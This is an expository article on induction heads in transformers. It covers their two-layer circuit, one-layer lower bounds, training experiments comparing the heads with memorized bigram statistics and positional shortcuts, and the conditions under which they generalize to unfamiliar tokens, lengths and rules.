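# When learned induction circuits generalize beyond their training data

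## Induction heads, memorized statistics and three kinds of unfamiliar input

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. For example, if "Barack Jones" appears once in a text, an induction head makes "Jones" a more likely prediction when "Barack" appears again. The network learns this rule during training. Because the rule doesn't depend on particular tokens, it should work on names, lengths and combinations that the training text never contained.

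Learned induction circuits often generalize beyond their training data, but not always. A network can also reach a good training score by storing facts about its training data instead of learning a general rule, and those facts stop being useful when the input changes. Researchers have studied when training produces each outcome, using experiments on small transformers, simplified models with solvable equations, proofs, and interventions on large pretrained models.

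Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered induction heads while analyzing toy transformers with at most two layers, and found them only in those with two. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed 34 transformers through training. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in predictions as the context grows. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but weaker and largely correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since added some causal evidence from pretrained models. Zeroing the output of every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance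 on synthetic sequences and left a 3-billion-parameter model only somewhat above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Write $z_t$ for the token at position $t$. The model first replaces it with a vector, the sum of a token embedding and a positional embedding:

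$$x_t = e(z_t) + p_t.$$

Each layer then adds something to this vector. Attention is the step that moves information between positions, and a single attention head performs the update

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_r)}.$$

The key-query matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how strongly position $t$ attends to position $s$. The fraction on the right, a softmax, turns the attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. The value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what an attended position contributes. Real transformers run many heads in parallel and add feed-forward layers, which act on each position separately. The model then compares the final vector with an output embedding $u(k)$ for every token $k$, and another softmax turns the resulting scores, or logits, into probabilities.

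Training minimizes a loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps, $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out the gradient for a single matrix that sits between fixed input and output embeddings:

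$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat p(k|z) - p(k|z))\, u(k)\, e(z)^\top\big].$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the true frequency. Every step therefore adds a weighted sum of outer products, each linking one input vector to one output vector. Such a matrix is an associative memory. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, $u(j)^\top W e(i)$ is roughly the weight stored for the pair $(i,j)$. Generalization therefore looks a bit surprising, because gradient descent stores pairs in the weights and a token that never occurs in training contributes no pairs.

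### The circuit on one short sequence

Take a sequence of seven tokens, with the comma and the full stop counted separately:

*Yesterday , Barack Jones arrived . Barack*

The text contains one earlier "Barack", at position 3, followed by "Jones" at position 4. "Barack Jones" is an in-context bigram, a pair of consecutive tokens that appears in this text and perhaps nowhere else.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. In the construction by Bietti and colleagues, its key-query matrix is $W^1_{QK} = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$. Each position therefore attends to the one before it, regardless of its token, and adds $W^1_{OV}\, e(z_{t-1})$ to its own vector. Position 4 then holds "Jones" plus a transformed copy of "Barack", and position 5 holds "arrived" plus a transformed copy of "Jones".

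The induction head itself sits in the second layer. From position 7, its score for position $s$ contains the term

$$e(z_7)^\top\, W^2_{QK}\, W^1_{OV}\; e(z_{s-1}),$$

which compares the current token with the predecessor of position $s$. Only position 4 has "Barack" as its predecessor, so position 7 attends there. The head then passes on "Jones" through its own value-output matrix, which raises the logit for "Jones". Suppose a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0. Position 4 then receives a share of $e^6/(e^6+6)$, about 98.5 per cent of the attention.

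The circuit depends on the product $M = W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$. For it to work, $e(a)^\top M e(b)$ must be large when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and close to zero otherwise, so $M$ has to act roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix on token embeddings. The first layer can only write vectors in the column space of $W^1_{OV}$, and the second layer's scores depend only on the part of a key in the row space of $W^2_{QK}$. If these subspaces are orthogonal, $M$ is zero and the copy of "Barack" at position 4 has no effect on attention.

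In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) describe an ideal case in which the two subspaces are equal, $\mathrm{span}(W^1_{OV}) = \mathrm{span}((W^2_{QK})^\top)$, but they expect real models to meet this condition only approximately. In a small transformer they trained to copy, the subspaces went from roughly random to closely aligned around step 2,000, just as errors on unfamiliar sequences dropped.

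There is more than one way to get a working $M$, though, and the difference matters a lot for generalization. Bietti and colleagues build the second layer from a list $Q$ of trigger tokens, the tokens whose successors the model must copy:

$$W^2_{QK} = \sum_{k \in Q} e(k)\,\big(W^1_{OV}\, e(k)\big)^\top.$$

This circuit matches tokens on the list and gives a score near zero to anything else. In a transformer trained with a fixed set of triggers, the induction head was indeed active only on those triggers. A circuit whose matrix is close to a true multiple of the identity would match any token. Both can be called induction heads, and they behave identically on familiar triggers.

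### Why two layers

In a one-layer model, the key at position 4 depends only on the token "Jones" and its position. It doesn't include the fact that "Barack" came just before, so the final "Barack" has nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention models instead learn tables of skip-trigrams, which are associations between an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token.

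Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the intuition into a theorem. In their version of the task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can solve this for sequences of length $n$ only if

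$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

meaning that the product grows at least in proportion to $n$. Three symbols in the alphabet are enough to force this. Two layers get by with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and on the order of $\log n$ bits.

The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. Since Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits. To combine their information into one sequence, Alice puts her bits in the even positions, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. A final question mark ends the sequence. With Alice's bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob's index 2, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, and an induction head outputs 0, the bit Bob wants.

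In a single layer, the attention output at the last position is a ratio of sums. Each term depends on one position's token and the final query, and both players know that query. Alice can therefore add up her own terms and send Bob the totals, using roughly $mp$ bits per head. Bob then adds his terms and computes the answer. So $hmp$ must be at least of order $k = (n-1)/2$, because otherwise the players would solve the puzzle with fewer bits than it requires.

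The theorem limits size, so it does not rule out a very large single layer at a fixed length. Its bound also depends on precision, but *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points to a later technique that gives one-layer lower bounds even at infinite precision. The gap between one and two layers also appears in practice at small scale. On the synthetic text of Bietti and colleagues, one layer predicted about 55 per cent of the copyable tokens, while two layers predicted 95 per cent or more.

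An induction circuit normally needs two layers, but the number depends on what the input vectors already contain. With standard inputs, *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that two attention layers with one head each are enough, without feed-forward layers. A single layer is enough if the architecture itself mixes neighbouring positions into the keys and values, as *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves for one such design. Without positional embeddings, the known construction, from *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), uses three layers, the first of which only recovers the positions.

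### Other ways to predict the next token

An induction head is one of several solutions that training might find for the seven-token sequence above. The simplest is the global bigram, the probability of one token following another across the whole training set. A feed-forward layer can store the full table as an associative memory, $W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi(j|i)\, u(j)\, e(i)^\top$, where $\pi(j|i)$ is the frequency with which $j$ follows $i$. Trained on ordinary news text, the layer would continue "Barack" with "Obama", which is a good guess on average but wrong for this sequence.

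The model can also memorize individual items. If the training set contained this exact sentence, or only a few dozen names that recurred often, the weights can link some recognizable feature of the sentence directly to "Jones". The model then predicts correctly, but it would still predict "Jones" if the surname at position 4 were changed to "Silva".

The positional shortcut is harder to spot. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) study training sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, then a trigger and its successor, then another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$, so the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$. The example has this form with $\ell = 2$: the last token is at position 7 and the answer is at position 4. A head that copies from position 4 whenever the text reaches position 7 is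 right every time without comparing tokens. If the sentence is reordered as *Barack Jones arrived late yesterday . Barack*, the same head outputs "late" instead of "Jones".

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Test inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, or almost never produces, are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers very different tests, so an OOD result means little unless one knows what changed. Song and colleagues, for instance, test copying on longer repeated segments (25 tokens, against 10 to 19 in training) and make every token equally likely, whereas training favoured some over others. They keep the same vocabulary of 64 tokens.

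Unseen tokens are tokens that never appeared in training, or never in the role that the test gives them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as a symmetry in which the rule "return what followed the query last time" stays the same when the whole vocabulary is consistently relabelled. A model that depends only on the relation between tokens would pass a test on unseen tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, which is a weaker test because every token in those new sequences comes from the model's ordinary vocabulary.

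Longer contexts put tokens at positions, or at distances from each other, that training never covered. The first layer may not have learned to link position 5,000 to position 4,999. Attention also spreads across more tokens. With the match score of 6 assumed earlier, the right position receives 98.5 per cent of the attention among 7 tokens but only about 29 per cent among 1,000.

New combinations require the model to use together operations that it has learned separately. One example is copying a list of words while converting it to capitals. Another is a chained lookup, or $k$-hop task. If a text contains "Jones Lima" and "Barack Jones", a two-hop lookup from "Barack" goes through "Jones" and ends at "Lima". A model trained on one-hop and two-hop lookups might be given a three-hop lookup.

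Unseen transition rules change how often one token follows another, but not the tokens themselves. In a Markov chain, a table of probabilities determines which token follows the current one, and an experimenter can give each sequence its own table. The model then needs a statistical induction head, which averages over all earlier matches of the current token. After *a b a c a b a*, it should give *b* a probability of two thirds and *c* one third. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces such a circuit in a trained model. One stage forms pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a later stage selects the pairs that begin with the current token and reads out their frequencies. A memorizing model instead stores the training tables, so it has no correct probabilities for a new table.

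| Change at test time | Global bigram | Memorized item | Positional shortcut | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen token | Has no entry for it | Finds no stored item | Works if the answer keeps its usual position | Works if matching is a general identity test |
| Longer context or new distances | Works as well, or as badly, as before | Usually fails | Fails | Works if the previous-token head still functions and attention stays sharp |
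| New combination | Fails | Fails | Fails, except by luck of position | Performs one lookup; the rest needs other heads |
| Unseen transition rule | Returns an average over training | Returns a stored rule | Copies one token and ignores frequencies | Works if it averages over all matches |

In the table's first row, a positional shortcut can pass a test on unseen tokens because it doesn't depend on the trigger's identity. Passing that test therefore rules out memorized pairs, but ruling out memorized positions requires moving the tokens around. Even a perfect induction head works out of distribution only as long as patterns early in the text still hold later on, as Olsson and colleagues point out.

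### Training diversity and the perfect score

Training diversity is the number or spread of distinct items, rules, patterns or distances in the training data. A dataset can be diverse in one of these and not in another. For example, the positional shortcut still works on a dataset with a million different names if the gap between mentions is always the same. Random gaps prevent the shortcut, but if there are only fifty name pairs, a model can easily memorize them. Many of the experiments look for a diversity threshold, the level above which a model learns the in-context solution instead of memorizing. A threshold is meaningful only if we know what varied. Song and colleagues vary the pool of repeated patterns, while Kawata and colleagues prove their result for distances.

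The training score does not distinguish these solutions. In the equal-gap data of Kawata and colleagues, the positional shortcut reaches 100 per cent training accuracy, as an induction head does. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on training inputs, so two networks with the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. Testing on fresh data from the same distribution does not distinguish the solutions either.

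Gradient descent uses no further information either. In the gradient formula above, each update is proportional to the prediction error, $\hat p - p$. Once one solution has brought that error close to zero, the updates are small and do little to build another. If several solutions fit the data, the outcome may therefore depend heavily on which one lowers the loss first.

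## Training experiments: global bigrams against induction heads

Bietti and colleagues built a dataset in which a model needs both a global bigram table and an induction head. Their text generator has a vocabulary of 65 characters and normally picks each one using the bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare file, so "t" often leads to "h". In every new sequence, however, a few trigger characters get a successor of their own. If the generator makes "t" a trigger and gives it the successor "z", then "z" follows every "t" in that sequence. In the next sequence "t" may be back to normal, or lead to "k". With $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for the triggers and $o_1, \dots, o_K$ for their successors, the rule within one sequence is

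$$p(j|i) = \begin{cases} \pi(j|i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,}\\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{for any other successor of a trigger.}\end{cases}$$

No model can reliably predict a trigger's successor the first time the trigger appears. From the second occurrence on, an induction head can copy the successor from the context. The global bigram table is nearly useless for these predictions, because in most experiments the generator draws successors uniformly from 65 characters, so a fixed guess is right about 1.5 per cent of the time. The experiments therefore measure in-context accuracy only on the later occurrences of triggers, and use a separate global loss for the ordinary characters.

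The triggers can be the same few characters throughout training, or the generator can draw new ones for each sequence. An ordinary two-layer transformer reached over 99 per cent in-context accuracy with fixed triggers and 95 per cent with random ones. With random triggers, the induction head responds to every repeated character, including ordinary ones whose last successor does little to predict the next. The model therefore also has to learn when to use the copied character and when to use the table.

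### Weights as lists of pairs

To find out which matrix stores what, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network. They froze the embeddings at random 128-dimensional vectors. They also froze five of the attention matrices, three at their random starting values and the two query matrices at the identity. They trained only four matrices: the key-query matrices of the two layers ($W^1_{QK}$ and $W^2_{QK}$), the output part of the second layer's value-output matrix $W^2_{OV}$, and a linear feed-forward layer $W_F$. High-dimensional random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each trained matrix can work as an associative memory.

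A toy example shows what this means. Let $e(\text{Barack}) = (1,0,0)$ and $e(\text{Angela}) = (0,1,0)$, and let the vector $p = (0,0,1)$ mark some position in the text. On the output side, let $u(\text{Obama}) = (1,0)$ and $u(\text{Merkel}) = (0,1)$. Storing one pair with weight 3 and the other with weight 2 gives

$$W = 3\,u(\text{Obama})\,e(\text{Barack})^\top + 2\,u(\text{Merkel})\,e(\text{Angela})^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

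"Barack" at the marked position enters as $e(\text{Barack}) + p = (1,0,1)$. $W$ maps this to $(3,0)$, which is a score of 3 for "Obama" and 0 for "Merkel". The position has no effect because $W$ contains no pair for it. $W$ also contains no pair for a new name, so if the name's embedding is orthogonal to the stored ones, every output scores 0.

This makes progress easy to measure. For each of the three trained attention matrices, Bietti and colleagues list the pairs it should contain and count those for which the right partner gets the highest score. For the feed-forward layer, they measure how far the probabilities it gives on its own are from those in the global bigram table.

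### The order of learning

When all four matrices train together, the model learns the global bigrams first. The loss on ordinary characters falls quickly, and the feed-forward layer soon matches the Shakespeare table. The induction head's output matrix also improves early, but in-context accuracy barely rises until the key-query matrices improve too, which takes much longer.

In a second set of runs, Bietti and colleagues isolated the induction head by removing the feed-forward layer and training only on the successors of triggers. They froze chosen matrices for the first 300 steps. The key-query matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right pairs by itself, with attention still spread evenly over the whole text. The second layer's key-query matrix also learned more easily without the first layer's than the first layer's did without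 the second's. So the circuit forms from the top down, starting with the part closest to the prediction.

The simplification doesn't seem to be responsible for this. A version with trained embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalization (a rescaling step that real transformers use) gave similar curves. With four heads per layer, one head did most of the attending to previous tokens, but several heads shared the induction step, which made it harder to tell what each part did.

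### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues use a calculation to explain why learning proceeds from the top down, taking one gradient step on each matrix in turn. They assume a single trigger, uniform probabilities throughout, unlimited data and no feed-forward layer. The model has to predict only once per sequence, at the trigger's second occurrence.

The calculation rests on a general formula. Starting from zero, one gradient step on a matrix that maps an input vector to one of $N$ equally likely tokens gives

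$$W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k} u(k)\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all inputs. Whatever is equally common for every answer cancels out. In this way one step can pick a useful signal out of an input made up mostly of irrelevant vectors.

*The output matrix.* At the start, attention is uniform, so the second layer receives the average of all $T$ tokens in the text. Suppose the answer is "Jones". Then "Jones" must have occurred earlier, right after the trigger. In sequences with other answers, it occurs only by chance. Every other token is as common as before, so the difference $\mu_k - \bar\mu$ consists mainly of "Jones" itself, and the step stores

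$$u(k)^\top W^2_{OV}\, e(j) \approx \frac{\eta}{NT} \quad \text{if } j = k, \text{ and close to } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The head now raises the logit of any token it attends to. Predictions are still close to random because the head attends to all tokens equally.

*The second layer's key-query matrix.* Attending more to the answer's position would now help, so the gradient looks for whatever sets the key at that position apart. The first layer's attention is also still uniform, which means that the key at position $t$ contains a copy of every token up to $t$, each with weight $1/t$. Take a text of 100 tokens with the trigger at position 49 and the answer at position 50. The trigger makes up 2 per cent of the mixture at position 50. Its average share over all positions is only about 0.7 per cent, since the first 48 don't contain it at all. The answer's key is therefore richer in the trigger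 than a typical key, and the step links the trigger as a query to the trigger's copy in the key:

$$e(j)^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, e(i) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \text{at least of order } 1/T & \text{if } i = j, \\ \text{at most of order } T/N & \text{if } i \neq j.\end{cases}$$

At this stage, every position from 49 onwards contains some of the trigger, so attention is still too broad. It becomes sharper if position 50 takes in more of position 49. The gradient on the first layer's key-query matrix therefore strengthens the link from the answer's position to the one just before it. Because the answer appears at many positions across sequences, these links add up to a previous-token head.

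The second step is the weak point, because a match stands out from the errors only if $1/T$ is clearly larger than $T/N$, which requires a vocabulary larger than the square of the text length. The experiments used 65 characters and texts of length 256, far outside that range. Bietti and colleagues note that their bound on the errors is crude and that a finer analysis could improve it. The freezing experiment is still the main support for the top-down order. Bietti and colleagues also tested the output-matrix step on finite data, where a one-step estimate recovered the right pairs from a few tens of thousands of tokens.

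The calculation also explains which tokens the circuit will match. The second layer gets an entry for token $j$ from sequences in which $j$ was the trigger. With random triggers, every character eventually gets an entry, but common characters get stronger ones. After training, the entries for capital letters, which are rare in the Shakespeare file, were weaker than those for lower-case letters. A circuit of this kind approximates a general identity test by learning to match each token separately.

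### Late positions and relative encoding

Positions have the same problem. In the calculation, the link from position $t$ to position $t-1$ has a strength roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\,P(\text{first trigger at position } t-1).$$

This shrinks as $t$ grows, and in practice the probability does too, because a trigger usually first appears early in a text. In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, the previous-token head learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones.

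In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Shuo Wang and Issei Sato ask whether a different position encoding would help. With the absolute encoding used so far, every position has its own vector, so the network must learn separately that position 57 follows position 56 and that position 201 follows position 200. With relative encoding, the vector depends on the distance to the current token, so the previous token is always marked $r_{-1}$. Wang and Sato repeat the one-step calculation and find that the link to $r_{-1}$ has the same strength at every position.

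Both versions were trained on the trigger task with texts of 256 characters. The relative version stored over 90 per cent of the previous-token links. The absolute version lacked most of the links beyond position 128, even though its training texts were twice that long. So a network can fail at late positions even when it has seen them in training. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, though, and the theory covers a single step per matrix, so longer training might have filled in some of the missing links.

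In another test, they trained on 128 characters and evaluated on 256.

| Position encoding | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 positions | Attention score for previous token, first 128 | Attention score for previous token, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute version loses only a few points of accuracy even though its previous-token head nearly stops working, partly because the figures for 256 positions include the first 128. The induction head also needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger with a working link, and most triggers have already appeared in the first half. The prediction fails when a trigger first appears after position 128, because an absolute model then has no usable copy of it.

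In this simple setting, absolute encoding fails on unfamiliar positions, while relative encoding fails on unfamiliar tokens. In Wang and Sato's version of relative encoding, the query in the first layer consists of the token alone, so the matrix stores links of the form "from token $v$, look one step back". They point out that a token that never occurred in training has no such link, so the induction head doesn't activate. An absolute model would still attend to the previous token, since its links involve only positions, but the circuit as a whole may still fail because the second layer needs an entry for the trigger.

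### Why the bigram table comes first

The three-step calculation leaves out the feed-forward layer, so it can't prove that the model learns global bigrams before the induction head. Bietti and colleagues give an informal reason for this order. The feed-forward layer receives the current token's embedding directly, and the current token is already very useful for predicting the next one. At the start of training, the attention layers output an average over the whole text, in which the useful token has a weight of $1/T$, or 1 in 256. The global bigram table also needs only one matrix, and fitting it is a convex problem, meaning one without misleading local optima. The induction head needs three matrices, each of which depends on progress in the others.

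Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied this division of labour using a synthetic task in which some predictions involve both global statistics and the current context. The feed-forward layers tended to learn simple associations such as bigrams, while the attention layers concentrated on in-context reasoning. In their theory, gradient noise is a key factor behind the difference. They also removed parts of the pretrained Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found similar disparities on simple reasoning tasks. This suggests that the split is not limited to one toy network, though it is not absolute.

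The split between the feed-forward layer and the induction head was not clean in the simplified network of Bietti and colleagues either. Late in training, both the layer and the head's output matrix drifted somewhat from the pairs they were meant to store. A plausible reason is that the feed-forward layer also receives what the induction head has copied. With random triggers, it could use that information to determine whether the copied character or the table better predicts the next character.

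In this task, the induction head still forms when the model learns the bigram table first. The table fixes the errors on ordinary characters but leaves those on triggers almost unchanged. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the triggers, so the gradient keeps pushing the model towards the induction circuit. This explanation doesn't apply when the stored solution can also predict the answers, as when a model memorizes its training items.

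### When the table and the context disagree

A trained model contains both mechanisms, and sometimes they point to different tokens. To study this, Wang and Sato write down a two-layer transformer with an induction head in its attention layers and the full bigram table in its feed-forward layer. Let $q$ be the current token, and let $f(v)$ be the number of times that $v$ has followed $q$ in the context. If attention is sharp, then apart from a small correction when the text begins with $q$, the logit of $v$ is

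$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v|q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head. The two mechanisms simply add.

Suppose that after "Barack" the global table gives "Obama" a probability of 0.5 and "Jones" a probability of 0.001, a ratio of 500 to 1. The logits from the table are about $-0.7$ and $-6.9$. If "Barack Jones" is the only earlier match in the text, the induction head adds $\tau$ to "Jones", which overtakes "Obama" only if

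$$\tau > \ln 500 \approx 6.2.$$

With $\tau = 8$, "Jones" is about six times as likely as "Obama". With $\tau = 5$, the head still finds and copies the right token, but the model predicts "Obama". A test based only on the top prediction would then count the induction head as missing.

Conflicting evidence in the text makes this harder. If "Barack Jones" and "Barack Silva" each appear once, and "Silva" also has a table probability of 0.001, each surname gets only half of $\tau$. With $\tau = 8$ that is 4, less than 6.2, so the prediction goes back to "Obama". "Jones" would need to make up at least 78 per cent of the matches to be predicted.

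Wang and Sato note that the table never promotes a token in this model. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and the table can only lower logits, most of all those of rare successors. This description is partly a convention, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one could equally say that the table favours "Obama". A pair that never occurred in training has probability zero in the table, so its logarithm would be minus infinity, and no amount of evidence in the context could make up for that. Wang and Sato therefore replace zero with a small threshold $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the induction head needs a strength of nearly 14 to beat a token whose probability in the table is close to 1.

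The induction head's strength has to come from training. If every stored pair has weight 1, the head's contribution is just an attention weight, which can't exceed 1, so it can overturn odds of at most about 2.7 to 1. Weights this small also blur the first layer's attention, so the result depends partly on where the pairs occur. With large weights, only the pairs' counts matter.

To test the formula, Wang and Sato trained a model with relative encoding on pairs of capitals and countries such as "Tokyo Japan". They mixed in some false countries to make the table less certain. In each sequence, they also used five words as triggers and gave them random successors. They then tested the model on 1,000 prompts in which one capital appeared with two different words, neither of which the model had learned to pair with that capital. The more often a word followed the capital, the more often the model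 predicted it, and its preference switched from one word to the other when the two were about equally common.

Sometimes the model ignored both words and answered from the global table. This happened more when the two words were equally frequent, as in the "Jones" and "Silva" example. It also happened more when one word had nearly all the matches, which seems counterintuitive. Wang and Sato attribute this to the table's different values for the two words. One word's value may start so low that even the full $\tau$ can't raise it above the global answer's. As that word's share of the matches grows, the other word receives less of $\tau$, and neither can exceed the global answer. The explanation fits the formula, but they did not measure $\tau$ in the trained model to confirm it.

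The behavior of Bietti and colleagues' model was less strictly additive. With random triggers, its prediction usually followed the induction head. But if the copied character was also among the table's top predictions, the model tended to follow the table.

### Changing the triggers and their successors

Bietti and colleagues found that the induction head took longer to form when sequences had fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when triggers were random rather than fixed. They suspect that few or rare triggers slow learning of the output matrix because the data then contain fewer successors to copy. Random triggers seem to slow learning of the key-query matrices, since the second layer has to store many more characters.

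With fixed triggers, the circuit forms sooner and reaches a higher score, so it looks better on the training curves, but it works only on those triggers. Training with random triggers takes longer but produces a circuit that responds to any repeated character.

Bietti and colleagues trained one model with successors drawn uniformly and another with successors drawn from the Shakespeare table, so that a trigger "t" would often be followed by "h", as in ordinary text. They then tested each model on both kinds of text. The uniform text was OOD for the second model because triggers could have successors that rarely or never follow them in ordinary text, although all the characters were familiar.

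The model trained on uniform successors did well on both tests. The model trained on table successors lost accuracy on the uniform test, even though its training successors had also varied from sequence to sequence and it had learned a copying circuit from them. According to measurements of individual matrices, the difference lies in the output matrix and the second layer's key-query matrix, which stored pairs better after training on uniform successors. The previous-token head was about equally good in both models.

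Bietti and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data can improve generalization with little extra training. They also mention another possible cause. When successors come from the table, the feed-forward layer already predicts many of them, so the error on those tokens is small and little gradient reaches the induction head. Uniform successors are both more varied and harder to predict from the table, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from variety and how much from removing the easier solution.

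## Training experiments: how much repetition and variety an induction head needs

In the trigger task, a model copies one character at a time. Song and colleagues instead trained small transformers to copy whole segments, and limited how many different segments the training data could contain.

Each training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. The generator draws a segment of 10 to 19 tokens, puts two copies of it at random places and fills the rest with noise. It samples all tokens from a power-law distribution, so a few are common and most are rare. Every training step uses new sequences. The gap between the copies varies, so the model can't rely on copying from a fixed distance back.

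The OOD test described earlier uses 25-token segments and equally likely tokens. Song and colleagues count errors only in the second copy and skip its first few tokens, because the start of a repeat looks just like noise.

A transformer with one attention layer never learned to copy. After 20,000 steps, its predicted probabilities followed the power law on both ordinary and OOD sequences. It had learned which tokens are common, but this doesn't help when all tokens are equally common.

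A two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, starts out the same way. It first predicts the most common tokens regardless of context, so its error falls on ordinary sequences but not on OOD ones. Song and colleagues call this the weak learning phase. The rule-learning phase begins around step 2,000, when both errors drop sharply. The OOD error ends up lower than the ordinary one, which Song and colleagues attribute to the longer segments. Another likely reason is that uniform sequences contain fewer accidental repeats of common tokens, which can draw an induction head's attention to the wrong position. Larger transformers, with up to eight layers of eight heads, go through similar transitions.

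### Measuring whether the layers fit together

To measure how well the second layer reads what the first layer writes, Song and colleagues take the ten strongest output directions of $W^1_{OV}$ as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the ten directions to which $W^2_{QK}$ is most sensitive in the keys as the columns of $U$. (These are singular vectors of the two matrices.) The subspace-matching score is

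$$\sigma_{\max}(U^\top V) = \max_{\|a\|=\|b\|=1} (Ua)^\top (Vb),$$

the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they share at least one direction.

This measure is lenient, because two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of the model's 64-dimensional space would typically score around 0.7. But Song and colleagues got similar results when they averaged over all ten directions and when they varied the number of directions from 5 to 20.

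Their diagonal score is closer to what the circuit needs. It takes the product $M = W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$ and compares its diagonal entries with all its entries:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean}(M_{ii}) - \text{mean}(M_{ij})}{\text{standard deviation}(M_{ij})}.$$

A high value means that $M$ looks like a multiple of the identity plus noise. Both scores jump at the same time as OOD accuracy, at the start of the rule-learning phase. This timing is consistent with alignment between the layers producing the generalization, but can't prove that it does.

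### A limited pool of patterns

In another set of runs, Song and colleagues took every repeated segment from a pool of patterns drawn before training. The noise and the positions still changed from sequence to sequence. With 1,000 patterns, the model learned to copy unfamiliar segments. Learning to do this took more and more steps as the pool shrank towards 750. With fewer than about 740 patterns, no model generalized well within 20,000 steps, although models with small pools made few errors on the patterns they had trained on.

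A model trained on only 100 patterns had very different attention maps. On an out-of-distribution sequence, both of its heads attended along diagonal lines unrelated to the first copy's position. So the model hadn't learned a weak copying circuit that failed on longer segments.

Memorization has an advantage in this task. Once the weights store a pattern, the model can predict most of it from the first few tokens in both copies, while an induction head can only help with the second. The model also gets a lot of practice on each pattern. In 20,000 steps with batches of 50, it sees a million sequences, so each pattern in a pool of 740 comes up about 1,350 times.

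Pools smaller than the cutoff of 740 might only delay the induction head. Formation time was already rising as the pool shrank, and it might pass 20,000 steps near 740 and keep growing. Alternatively, there might be a pool size below which the head never forms. We can't distinguish these possibilities if every run stops at step 20,000. The cutoff is therefore a diversity threshold for one training budget, and there is no reason to expect the same number with another vocabulary or model.

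### Which repetitions matter in text

Every sequence in the copying task contains a long repeat, but repeats in ordinary text are much less regular. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They tested each model on random sequences repeated twice. Their prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

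In these runs, the number of steps $U$ before the score began to rise depended on the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence):

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens, before an induction head forms. With 512 sequences per step, it gives only about 780 steps, but these contain roughly 400 million tokens. Larger batches therefore reduce the number of steps needed but increase the number of tokens.

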